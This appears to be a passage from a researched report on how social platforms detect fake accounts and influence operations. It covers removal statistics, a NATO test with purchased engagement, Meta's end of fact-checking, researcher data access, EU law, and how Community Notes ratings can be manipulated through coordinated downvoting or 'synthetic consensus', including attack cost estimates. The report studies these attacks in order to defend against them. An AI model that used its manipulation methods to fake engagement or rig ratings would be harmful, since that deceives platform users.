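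On 14 October, three weeks before the US midterm elections, X said it had suspended 13,000 accounts connected with operations involving Iran, China and Russia. The company attributed the suspensions to "proactive sweeps and investigations" and said the accounts had targeted candidates across the political spectrum. It did not say how many accounts were linked to each country (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*).

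### Why removal counts do not measure resilience

The most useful figure would be the share of fake accounts that a platform catches:

detection rate = removed / (removed + missed)

Companies publish how many accounts they remove but not how many they miss. X's 13,000 removals in October would be 93% of the total if it missed 1,000 accounts, but about 1% if it missed a million. Removals can also rise either because a platform's detection improves or because attackers create more accounts.

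X has given a rare hint of how many accounts it misses. In January 2026, Nikita Bier, then its head of product, wrote that the Chinese government floods X's search results with pornography during political unrest so that people in China cannot find news about it. Asked how this could continue, he said the government had a pool of 5 to 10 million accounts registered before X tightened its sign-up process (Zhang, 2026, *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*). If the August bot farm came from that pool, X had removed between 2% and 4% of it. Zhang also notes that Twitter, as X was then called, suspended a Chinese network of about 200,000 accounts in August 2019. X announced another of about the same size seven years later, after many removals in between.

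Removed accounts also differ widely in reach. In August 2026, Meta removed a different Iranian network with only four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of its Instagram personas, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas*. The network Meta had removed earlier was more than eight times larger, with 300 accounts and pages, but had only about 41,000 followers on Instagram.

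Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, checked X's August announcement by searching the university's archive of suspended X accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reports that Linvill found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill called the episode a "non-story". His search covered only accounts that used that hashtag, not the rest of the bot farm. For those accounts, X's detection worked very well, because it stopped them before they had an audience. The August announcement had 3.2 million views and probably reached far more people than the posts did.

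Removal can also be temporary. On 30 October, sixteen days after X announced its pre-election removals, the research firm Graphika reported that accounts from Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence network, were posing as American voters on X. One appeared to replace an account that had already been removed. Another had more than 200,000 followers and presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture. Tang (2026), in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, quotes Linvill's view that Spamouflage is bad at imitating Americans and has been more effective at harassing members of the Chinese diaspora.

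Wrong removals are just as hard to count. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That is a share of everything posted, most of it harmless, rather than of what Meta removed. With 200 billion posts, a rate just under 0.1% would mean almost 200 million wrong removals. Meta also disclosed that a software bug briefly more than doubled its false positives in late 2025.

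Mistakes in the days before an election are especially harmful because a candidate who loses an account has little time to replace it. News Facts Network's *Dan Sullivan’s X Account Flagged as Inauthentic Days Before Alaska Senate Vote* (2026) reports that X temporarily suspended the Republican senator's campaign account on 30 October. IBTimes UK's *Meta Faces Election Interference Questions After Angie Nixon's Latino Instagram Is Suspended* (2026) reports that Nixon, a Senate candidate in Florida, said Meta had temporarily suspended her Spanish-language Instagram account.

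### A test with known fakes

An outsider can test what a platform misses by planting fakes and counting how many stay up. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research body in Riga, has done this since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the results of the centre's latest round, which ran from September to November 2025.

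The researchers opened 28 fake accounts, four on each of seven platforms (Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, X, Bluesky and the Russian network VKontakte). They published 126 posts with no political content and ordered engagement for them (likes, comments, shares, views and followers) from ten commercial sellers. Engagement makes a post look popular and can lead a platform's ranking system to show it to more people. The sellers delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares from 30,011 different accounts. The researchers report a total cost of €252, but they give the same figure for a separate advertising test, so one of the two may be an error.

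They then checked which accounts were still there after five weeks, and how much of the engagement was still visible after four. The last column of the table below gives a rough estimate of the attacker's cost per surviving account, calculated by dividing the price of a fake account by the share of accounts that survived.

| Platform | Price of one fake account | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement still visible | Cost per surviving account |
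|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | €0.715 | 96% | 70% | about €18 |
| X | €0.013 | 82% | 43% | €0.07 |
| YouTube | €0.067 | 55% | 56% | €0.15 |
| Bluesky | €0.116 | 55% | 100% | €0.26 |
| Facebook | €0.086 | 39% | 79% | €0.14 |
| Instagram | €0.008 | 22% | 84% | €0.01 |
| TikTok | €0.072 | 4% | 68% or 83% | €0.08 |

(Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two different figures for the engagement left on TikTok.)

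On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in the 2024 round. But the removal rate alone is a poor guide to an attacker's costs. X removed 82% of the accounts and TikTok only 4%, yet a surviving account costs about the same on both because X accounts are so cheap to buy. This estimate of the cost per surviving account is crude, since the accounts on sale may differ from the ones that sellers used to deliver likes.

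Deleting fake accounts does not always remove the false popularity they gave to posts. VKontakte deleted almost all of the fake accounts but left 70% of their engagement in place. Bluesky deleted more than half of the accounts but none of their engagement.

On average, about 76% of the fake engagement arrived within 72 hours, compared with about 96% in 2024. The researchers take the slower delivery as a sign of better defenses. Even so, most of it arrived in the first three days, when most posts get most of their attention, so later removals would come too late to prevent much of the exposure.

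#### Reported and unreported posts

Five weeks after the purchase, the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts to each platform. Five days later, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them. Facebook removed the largest share, while X removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. X and VKontakte had removed the most accounts on their own but removed the fewest after a report. One likely reason is that their software had already examined the reported accounts and let them through, and a user's report did little to change that result.

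Direct contact with a company worked better. The researchers wrote to all the platforms, but only TikTok replied and agreed to a discussion. TikTok removed the fake activity from a sample of manipulated posts that they shared with it, but the same kind of activity stayed on the posts they had not shared. TikTok could evidently recognize the fakes once it looked, so its weak result came from checking too few posts. Few users who report a suspicious account can expect a meeting with the company, so this route does not help the public much.

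#### Advertising and automation

Attackers can also buy advertising, which the platform itself distributes. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought ready-made fake advertising accounts for Meta, TikTok and YouTube, and set one up by hand for X. For €130, their ads received 206,234 views and 200 likes. They also ordered fake comments for the ads. On Instagram, the sellers delivered more than three times the number ordered within 72 hours. On X and YouTube they delivered between a fifth and a quarter, on Facebook less than 1%, and on TikTok none. TikTok was the best platform at keeping fake comments off ads, although it was the worst at removing fake accounts.

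The researchers also automated the posting. A spreadsheet held the prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the posts, another service produced images of a consistent character, and a commercial tool published everything to all seven platforms with no further human work. GPT-4o was already an old model at the time. Producing and publishing posts is no longer difficult, so a platform's main opportunities to stop a campaign are when someone opens an account and when the account starts to behave like others. Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended the accounts that the researchers had created automatically. X and Instagram required a puzzle meant to stop software, which a paid service solved, and TikTok and YouTube required no puzzle.

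#### What the test can and cannot measure

Bulk sellers of likes don't try very hard to hide, so the survival rates probably understate how long a careful operation would last. Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells detection tools and contributed an analysis to the study, finds that newer fake accounts interact less with one another and instead comment under posts by journalists and influencers. It examined 3,622 profiles that discussed the Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025 and classified 22% as inauthentic. On the other hand, platforms may put their best investigators on political operations, and the researchers deliberately avoided politics, so the test measures routine defenses against ordinary fakes.

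The ordinary fake accounts that sold likes to the researchers also promoted political or military content on every platform except Instagram, including praise of China's armed forces. On VKontakte they spread pro-Kremlin material. VKontakte removed the largest share of fake accounts and requires government-backed identity checks for advertisers, which fits the argument that a strict central authority can keep out impostors. But Kremlin narratives thrive there, so its success at identifying accounts did not make it a more reliable source of information.

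X shows a milder version of the same mismatch. It removed more of the fake engagement than any other platform, but its overall score fell slightly, partly because it had published no transparency report on its activity since 2024. Without such reports, outsiders may be unable to confirm that an owner is defending a platform well.

### When the owner changes the rules

A central platform that tries to catch deception may fail, and it can also change its policy on what to catch. On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its third-party fact-checking program in the United States.

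Meta had started its fact-checking program in December 2016. Independent organizations, about ten of them in the US, chose posts that seemed doubtful, investigated them and rated their accuracy. When they rated a post false, Meta attached the fact-check and showed the post to fewer people. The checkers did not remove anything. Meta replaced the checkers with its own version of Community Notes.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, gave the reasons in a post titled *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*. He argued that the fact-checkers' political biases affected what they chose to check, and that a program meant to inform people had too often become a tool for censorship. He also said Meta's wider moderation had gone too far. In December 2024 the company was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and Kaplan estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes.

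The fact-checkers replied that they had only rated posts, and that Meta had decided what to do with those posts. Critics also pointed to the timing, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison, and when asked whether Meta was responding to his threats, he said "probably". Meta's arguments about error do not depend on its motives, but the company could have reduced mistaken removals without ending the fact-checks, which removed nothing.

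The program's structure matters more for resilience than the motive. On paper, separate newsrooms and nonprofits did the checking, and no attacker could have fooled all of them with one trick. But Meta was a common cause of failure, because they all depended on it for payment and for the labels that made their work visible. One decision by Meta ended the program for every American user at once. The checkers could continue the work on their own websites, where far fewer people would see it.

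Meta kept searching for covert networks and publishing threat reports after the decision, and the Iranian and Russian removals described above all came later. The change affected false claims posted by real people, or by fake accounts that Meta had not yet found.

### Who can check the checkers

Meta and X have also reduced what outsiders can see. Before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company often gave researchers the posts of networks it had removed. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of such networks between 2019 and 2024. DiResta describes one of the last exchanges, on 26 October 2022, the day before Musk completed his purchase. Twitter released six datasets from Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterms. The datasets contained 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) had received no likes.

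DiResta has a stake in this history because she helped run a Stanford election project that Republican politicians accused of censorship, but anyone can compare the two kinds of disclosure. The 2022 release let outsiders check Twitter's description against the posts. In August 2026, X named no accounts, and Linvill could test its claim only because Clemson kept its own archive and X's screenshots happened to show a rare hashtag.

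When Twitter ended free access to its programming interface in 2023, Musk said that scammers and people trying to manipulate opinion were abusing it. Larger volumes of data then rose in price to tens of thousands of dollars a month, which few universities can afford. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which, according to Columbia Journalism Review, had helped researchers analyze data from Facebook and Instagram. Meta argued that CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture of what people saw. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes some data that CrowdTangle lacked, but it is open only to approved researchers at academic and nonprofit institutions, so most newsrooms lost access.

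#### The October 2026 dispute over Russian bots

Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centers of Yandex, a Russian technology company. Soon afterwards, posts on X claimed that the strikes had silenced Russian-run accounts that supported Germany's AfD party, Trump's MAGA movement and Britain's Reform UK. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, promoted the idea, and six of the posts drew 6.3 million views in total.

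The main evidence was a chart from the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, which showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4% of its recent peak. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* explains that most of this traffic comes from the software that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine. The chart does not count social media accounts, so it would have looked the same if every Russian social media bot had kept working.

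Graphika then counted posts in the communities named in the rumor. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in its AfD sample published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than the 42,040 posts from 1,037 accounts a week earlier. That community's Sunday total had moved by as much as 38% from one week to the next. Graphika also found no notable drop in the MAGA or Reform UK communities, and saw the clearest declines in Russian-speaking spaces. In *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, an analysis for the German research group CeMAS, Holnburger (2026) also found the viral charts misleading, though he thought the strikes might still have consequences.

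A Ukrainian study points partly the other way. Vivdych (2026), in *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*, reports that the group CAT-UA tracked pro-Kremlin messages on five topics and found fewer on three of them on 8 and 11 October, when strikes halted two of the data centers. The timing suggests a link, but the sample is small and Vivdych calls the signs indirect. Both findings can be true if some Russian operations lost their servers for a day while the Western communities in the rumor were mostly real Westerners.

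All of these researchers worked from outside the platforms. X could have counted the accounts that normally logged in through Russian networks but had stopped, although operators who hide their location would have made the count less accurate. DiResta's *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (2026) argues that the rumor rested largely on how social media felt to people. In a passage quoted in Heer's *Evidence Does Not Show Decreased Russian Propaganda After Ukrainian Strikes on Yandex* (2026), she connects this to a wider loss of the ability to investigate manipulation, as platforms cut access to data and "disinformation" became a politically contentious word. Without better data, false rumors about bots can spread as easily as the false stories bots post.

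### What EU law requires

The European Union places the strongest legal limits on a platform owner's discretion. Its Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, puts special duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X. Each must assess every year how its service could harm elections, public debate or public security, including through fake accounts and automated manipulation. It must then take reasonable and effective measures against the risks it finds, and pay for an independent audit every year. Fines for breaches can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

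The act also protects users from wrongful removals. A platform that deletes a post or suspends an account must give the user its reasons and a way to appeal, whether or not the account is fake. The company therefore cannot simply remove more accounts to look diligent.

The EU's Digital Services Act does not require platforms to remove lawful falsehoods or employ fact-checkers. Support for fact-checking comes from a separate Code of Conduct on Disinformation, which companies may join or leave. X left the code's predecessor in 2023. Meta still reports under the code, and one of its reports describes a covert operation in Poland and Belarus that it disrupted in the second half of 2025. Since the code is voluntary, Meta could in principle legally extend its January 2025 decision to end US fact-checking to Europe, but it would have to show regulators that it was still controlling the risks.

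The act's strongest response to the loss of data access is a right of access for researchers. Platforms must give qualifying researchers access to public data, and since October 2025 vetted researchers can also apply through a national regulator for non-public data. That month, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers and for selling blue check marks that misled users about who was verified.

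This access lets outside researchers audit a platform but leaves decisions to the platform, which keeps its central view of logins and its ability to remove a network in one action. But researchers may use the access only to study risks in the EU, so it offers little help to someone who wants to examine the accounts that X suspended before the American midterms. Applying for private data also takes far longer than the few days it took the rumor about Yandex to spread around the world.

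## Community Notes: can a small group fake agreement?

Community Notes, the volunteer-written corrections that Meta copied from X, began in 2021 as Twitter's Birdwatch. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows everyone the notes that score well enough. A stolen password let an attacker publish at the Polish Press Agency, but no editor approves a note on Community Notes, so an attacker there would have to win the volunteers' vote.

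If Community Notes used a simple majority vote, anyone with enough accounts could win it. X's bridging algorithm makes cheating harder by favoring notes supported by people who usually disagree. To push a bad note into view, one group of accounts has to look like two groups with opposing views.

### How the algorithm scores a note

The algorithm treats a "helpful" rating as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then models every rating as a sum:

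predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The overall average is a baseline common to all ratings, for which Selvam and colleagues use 0.17. Volunteers who call most notes helpful have high leniency, so their helpful ratings count for less. Viewpoints are numbers that mostly fall between −1 and 1. The algorithm picks the viewpoints, leniencies and helpfulness scores that bring its predictions as close as possible to the actual ratings. Two volunteers who rate the same notes in opposite ways get viewpoints of opposite sign. The viewpoint scale has no labels, but in practice it usually matches the political left and right.

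X repeats this calculation every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). X shows a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes several other checks.

A small example shows why one-sided support is not enough for a note to pass the threshold. Suppose that four raters with viewpoint +0.8 rate a note helpful (1), four with viewpoint −0.8 rate it not helpful (0), and all eight have zero leniency. If you plot each rating against the rater's viewpoint, the algorithm in effect fits a straight line through the points. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint, and its height at viewpoint zero, minus the overall average, is the note's helpfulness. Here that height is 0.5 and the overall average is 0.17, so the note's helpfulness is 0.33, which is below the threshold.

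Now 36 more people with viewpoint +0.8 rate the note helpful. The line still runs through the same two points, so the score does not change.

| Ratings | Share calling it helpful | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in favor at +0.8, 4 against at −0.8 | 50% | 0.625 | 0.33 |
| 40 in favor at +0.8, 4 against at −0.8 | 91% | 0.625 | 0.33 |
| 4 in favor at +0.8, 4 in favor at −0.8 | 100% | 0 | 0.83 |

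The real calculation also penalizes large values, to stop a few ratings from producing an extreme score. Laprevotte shows that the penalty on helpfulness works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note:

score = average support × ratings / (ratings + 9)

The algorithm calculates average support by subtracting the overall average, the raters' leniency and the effect of viewpoint from the ratings. The unanimous note in the last row would score 0.83 × 8/17 = 0.39 and stay hidden until a ninth person rated it helpful. A note therefore needs enough ratings, as well as high average support, to reach the threshold of 0.40. The penalty also lowers the scores of the two one-sided notes, to about 0.16 and 0.26.

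All of this depends on describing a person's viewpoint with a single number. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses one number "to avoid overfitting", which means finding patterns in noise, and expects to add dimensions as its data grow. Selvam and colleagues add that extra dimensions might capture differences in writing style or humor, and the algorithm would then reward notes for bridging those differences. One dimension is a reasonable simplification for American politics. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) cites research in which a single dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress.

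Community Notes may suit other countries less well. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026), Meta's Oversight Board, which advises the company on content decisions, warns that where ethnicity, religion, language and caste all divide people, the algorithm may look for agreement across the wrong division. Majority groups that disagree about politics could then agree on a misleading note about a minority, and the note would pass.

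### Blocking agreement

A rule that requires both sides to agree gives each side something close to a veto, so hiding a good note should be easier than promoting a bad one. Truong, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). They used simulated data because in real data nobody knows which notes are truly helpful or which raters are honest. They created 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, and gave each note a true helpfulness, each rater a true leniency, and both a true viewpoint. They then generated about 1.8 million ratings in the same pattern as X's real ones and ran X's published code on them.

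Some of the raters were "bad", meaning they rated ordinary notes honestly but gave unhelpful ratings to notes that deserved to appear. When about 12% of all raters always did this, without coordinating, X showed none of the truly helpful notes. Every note it did show was unhelpful, though the number of unhelpful notes shown hardly changed.

The collapse is sudden because of a filter in X's code, which ignores raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match notes' final status. While bad raters are rare, the filter removes most of them. When their share nears 12%, they start to change which notes succeed, so their ratings match the outcomes and the filter no longer removes them.

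Truong and colleagues also simulated coordinated raters who voted down only the good notes with one viewpoint, as a party's supporters might. About 20% of raters could suppress all the targeted notes. The share of targeted notes that appeared fell from about 20% to about 1%, while notes with the opposite viewpoint were unaffected. The estimate of 20% of raters assumes that honest raters are not polarized and rate notes from both sides equally. Under other assumptions, 5% to 19% of raters were enough to suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes.

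Several other assumptions affect the result. Unlike real ones, the simulated bad raters always know which notes deserve to appear. Their viewpoints are also no different from those of honest raters, while real partisans would probably cluster on one side, and the algorithm would discount part of their opposition by attributing it to their viewpoint. The simulation uses a single dimension of viewpoint, which favors the algorithm because real opinions are more complicated. Even with no bad raters, the algorithm failed to show at least 30% of the helpful notes.

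The percentages are also shares of all raters. X's data from June 2025 contain 1,153,498 raters, so 12% would be about 138,000 accounts. Few attackers could run that many, but most wouldn't need to, because someone who wants to protect one politician from correction only has to affect the notes on that politician's posts.

Laprevotte's simulation is closer to that situation. He simulated a small group of coordinated accounts with established rating histories, each of which rated the same 20,000 notes once. X's main scoring formula had approved half of the notes, and the other half were still waiting for approval.

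| Coordinated accounts | Approved notes they could hide | Waiting notes they could push into view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 66.5% |

Five accounts could hide two thirds of the approved notes but promote only one in twenty-five of those waiting. Approved notes are vulnerable because most barely pass the threshold of 0.40. In Laprevotte's reconstruction, the notes that X shows have a median score of 0.416 and a median of 57 ratings. By the formula above, two "not helpful" ratings from people with zero leniency would lower a note with those values to 0.399. A note with a score of 0.24 and 57 ratings would need 25 "helpful" ratings from such people to reach 0.40.

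These figures overstate how fragile the live system is. Laprevotte used a simplified copy of the main formula, which approved only about 60% of the notes that X's version approved. The copy left out some of X's filters, and no honest raters responded to the attack. X also runs other scoring models, so a note the main model rejects can still be shown.

#### Five accounts in the 2024 UK election

After the 2024 British general election, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, identified five X accounts that had worked together to keep corrections off 84 posts by the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and other accounts tied to his party. The group voted down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. It also wrote notes arguing that the posts needed no correction, sometimes in identical words. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election.

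More notes than usual disappeared from these posts, but the group did not remove all the notes it opposed. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and the Conservatives, Labour and X did not answer its questions. It also found that the group's arguments were not always wrong, so removing some of the notes may have been justified.

The group's exact effect is hard to measure because notes on political posts often disappear even without a coordinated campaign. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes rerunning the algorithm without ratings from people whose views opposed those of a note's usual supporters. Notes that had appeared and then vanished gained the most. Ordinary opponents who rate a note late can therefore remove it, and five coordinated accounts look much like five such opponents.

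Some organizers coordinate votes openly. Columbia Journalism Review describes how a conspiracy account called Shadow of Ezra posted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note correcting the claim earned "helpful" status about three hours after it was proposed. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty other instances in which this channel and another one, The General, urged subscribers to rate notes. These voters may all have been real people with one account each, in which case an identity check would not have excluded them.

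### Manufacturing agreement

Pushing a bad note into view takes more work, because the support has to come from raters at both ends of the scale. But the algorithm infers a rater's viewpoint only from past ratings. If one person runs several accounts with opposing rating histories, the algorithm will treat their shared support for a note as agreement between people who usually disagree. Selvam and colleagues call this "synthetic consensus". It doesn't require a software flaw, because any system that infers people's views from their behavior can be misled by faked behavior.

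They tested the idea in simulation and found that fake accounts could spread themselves over the range from −0.4 to 0.4, a large part of the scale. They then took real notes less than two weeks old, because X locks a note's status after that, and calculated how many extra ratings each would need to reach 0.40. The table below gives the share that needed fewer than ten, both for the range that the simulated accounts achieved and for the wider range that real raters cover.

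| Notes with a score below | Fake accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Fake accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (X marks them "not helpful") | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (the bottom quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the bottom half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the bar) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Up to 10.7% of notes in the bottom half were open to manipulation, but that assumes fake accounts with more extreme viewpoints than the simulated accounts reached. The better-supported figure is 7.0%. The attack works mostly on notes that are already close to the approval threshold. No note that raters had clearly rejected could be promoted with fewer than ten ratings, so a small group could promote a doubtful note but not an obviously terrible one.

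The same analysis found that, in rare cases, a "not helpful" rating raises a note's score. If nearly all the ratings come from one side, a harsh rating from someone further out on that side can tilt the fitted line so that it crosses the middle at a higher point. Laprevotte also found that a "somewhat helpful" rating can lower a note's score. From a person with zero leniency, such a rating is worth 0.5 − 0.17 = 0.33, which is below the 0.40 bar, so it lowers the score of a note just above that bar and may help to hide it.

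#### What an attack would cost

Selvam and colleagues also estimated the attacker's cost per success, which few studies of deception attempt. Their formula for one note is

cost = model + (ratings needed × accounts per rating × cost per account) + (ratings needed × cost per rating)

The model is the software that an attacker would use to estimate where notes and raters stand. Training it would cost $20 at most, and the researchers treat this one-time expense as zero. An account costs about $3 a month, the price of a cheap prepaid phone plan, because Community Notes only admits people who verify a number from a trusted carrier. Casting a rating costs about $0.05, which is ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage. With ten ratings and one account for each, the total is

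0 + (10 × 1 × $3) + (10 × $0.05) = $30.50

Accounts make up $30 of this cost, so using AI to cast the ratings would save the attacker at most 50 cents. AI would be more useful for keeping many accounts' histories varied and believable over months.

The most effective defense therefore makes the attacker need more accounts. Suppose that X trusted only the ratings of people it had picked at random, and picked 1% of them. On average, an attacker would need 100 accounts to have one picked, so ten ratings would take 1,000 accounts:

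0 + (10 × 100 × $3) + (10 × $0.05) = $3,000.50

That would discourage a prankster but not a government. The 1% is an illustration and not a rate that X has announced.

The estimate could be too low or too high. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that X requires accounts to be at least six months old. An attacker who paid for the phone plans for all six months would spend $180 on ten accounts and $18,000 on 1,000. But the same accounts can attack more than one note. If ten accounts targeted 30 notes in a month, the phone plans would cost $1 per note, as long as X did not notice that the same ten accounts kept appearing together.

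### What X does about it

X's software searches for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes the same way, and it can discard their ratings or recalculate a note's score without them. This is the safeguard most directly aimed at synthetic consensus, because a group becomes easier to detect with each new note it targets.

X also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. If a note's score then falls too low, the note needs more ratings before it can appear. Another rule requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, which stops a one-sided crowd but does little against synthetic consensus, since the fake accounts are on both sides.

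The defense based on random selection came from the research with Selvam and colleagues. Anyone eligible can still rate any note, but X also asks randomly chosen contributors for ratings and calculates a second score from those ratings alone. If the two scores differ too much, the note does not appear. X introduced this defense before the researchers published their findings.

The researchers' 10.7% figure doesn't account for any of these safeguards, and it assumes that nobody else rates the note after the attack. A note that appears under a popular post attracts more raters, so a bad one may soon lose its status unless the attacker keeps adding fake ratings. However, the researchers used a simple method to choose each fake rating, and a better method might need fewer. They have not published an estimate of how often an attack would beat the complete system.

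Except for the search for coordinated accounts, the safeguards can only hold notes back. They make it harder to promote a false note, but they don't help a good note that a group has voted down. Voting down a good note is the easier attack, and it is the one Indicator found in Britain.

Making it harder to hide notes can make it easier to push them into view. Laprevotte proposes also publishing a note if the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence behind five notes X has already shown. In his simulation, this cut the share of notes that one established account could hide from 24.4% to 5.6%, but raised the share that five accounts could push into view from 4.0% to 17.7%. A stricter version lowered the second share to 11.9%, but published only a little over half as many additional notes.

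Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose past ratings, after adjusting for viewpoint, have tracked the quality of notes. The standard formula gives all raters equal influence on a note's helpfulness, whatever their record, and treats newcomers as politically neutral until they have rated enough notes. In tests on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, the new version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the standard formula's accuracy, and simulated attacks moved the scores of targeted notes much less. But it judges quality only by what other raters thought, so a group large enough to shift the consensus could probably earn extra weight for doing so, much as Truong's bad raters got past X's filter.

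### How few people make up the crowd

X's rule about its most active raters matters because a minority of raters do most of the rating. Nudo and colleagues analyzed about 184 million ratings up to December 2025 and found that 20% of raters had given about 80% of them. The most active tenth were also the most polarized, so the people with the most influence over notes are not typical of the volunteers.

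The researchers then reran X's open code without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters. Of the 152,565 publicly displayed notes, 4,587 (3%) no longer qualified for display, and another 7,768 notes lost their "not helpful" status. The test exaggerates the effect of those ten people quitting, because the researchers switched off the rule that locks a note's status after two weeks. But it shows that a system open to millions can still have hubs like those in the networks that Albert and colleagues studied. Taking over a few of the busiest accounts would give an attacker far more influence than creating the same number of new ones.

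### Open code, one operator

X publishes its code and data so that anyone can audit them, but attackers can also run the code to see which notes are close to the threshold and estimate where any account stands on the viewpoint scale. Selvam and colleagues point out that the code and data of most large recommendation systems are not public. X releases ratings after a 48-hour delay, so attackers must guess at the newest ones. Its terms also forbid manipulation, but that won't stop attackers who ignore them.

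Almost none of the evidence in this section would exist without that openness. Outsiders used X's code or ratings in all the simulations above, and one of those projects led to a new defense. Four of the seven researchers behind it work on Community Notes at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, so they had a reason to play down the system's faults, but anyone can repeat their calculations.

Secrecy would also protect less than it seems to. It would make scores harder for attackers to estimate, but attackers spend most of their money on accounts, and X can make those more expensive without hiding anything. Stricter identity checks would do this, though they would also shut out some honest volunteers.

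The crowd still depends on X. The company decides who may rate, which is the kind of central identity check that Douceur showed a large network of strangers needs. It also sets the threshold, chooses the safeguards and runs the only copy of the algorithm that affects what people see. An intruder or employee who altered that copy could change every note at once. Outsiders running the public code would have a good chance of noticing, though no sooner than two days later, and they could not restore the notes.

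X's owner can also change the rules. In February 2025, Musk complained that Community Notes was "being gamed" and said he was working on a fix (Indicator, 2025). He had been arguing over polls, cited in notes, that contradicted President Trump's claims about Volodymyr Zelensky's popularity. Manipulation does happen, so he may have had a point, but he was also the one person who could act on the complaint alone. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) describes the volunteers as working "for a private platform owned by a mercurial billionaire". If he closed the program, they would have nowhere to attach their notes.

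Meta's version also depends on one company, but it has no public record like X's. Indicator could trace how five accounts had voted on 84 posts because X publishes the ratings. Nobody outside Meta could have done this for Facebook at the time of the Oversight Board's opinion. Meta told the Board that it planned to publish data comparable to X's, but by March 2026 the Board had received only some general figures, in confidence. Truong and colleagues used X's code for their study because neither Meta nor TikTok gave researchers access to its algorithm or data. The Board advised Meta not to launch notes at first in countries with a history of large disinformation networks, and warned that AI would make such networks easier to build.

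## Community Notes: coverage, speed and the arrival of AI writers

Even when nobody manipulates the ratings, a good Community Note on a false post may never appear, or may appear after most readers have seen the post. From January 2021 to January 2025, X showed about 8% of the notes that volunteers proposed, and those notes appeared on average 26 hours after the post. The share shown has since risen slightly. Laprevotte counted 857,256 notes written between 10 November 2025 and 30 August 2026, and X had shown 91,670 of them, or 10.7%.

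It is harder to tell whether notes now arrive sooner. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, the Washington think tank R Street's analysis of notes from September 2025 to March 2026, reports a median of about six hours between a note's submission and its first verdict of helpful or not helpful. This can't be compared directly with the older figure of 26 hours, which is counted from when the post goes up. R Street's average was 21 to 22 hours, and a tenth of the notes took about 45 hours or longer. The median did fall during those seven months, from 7.5 hours to about 5.

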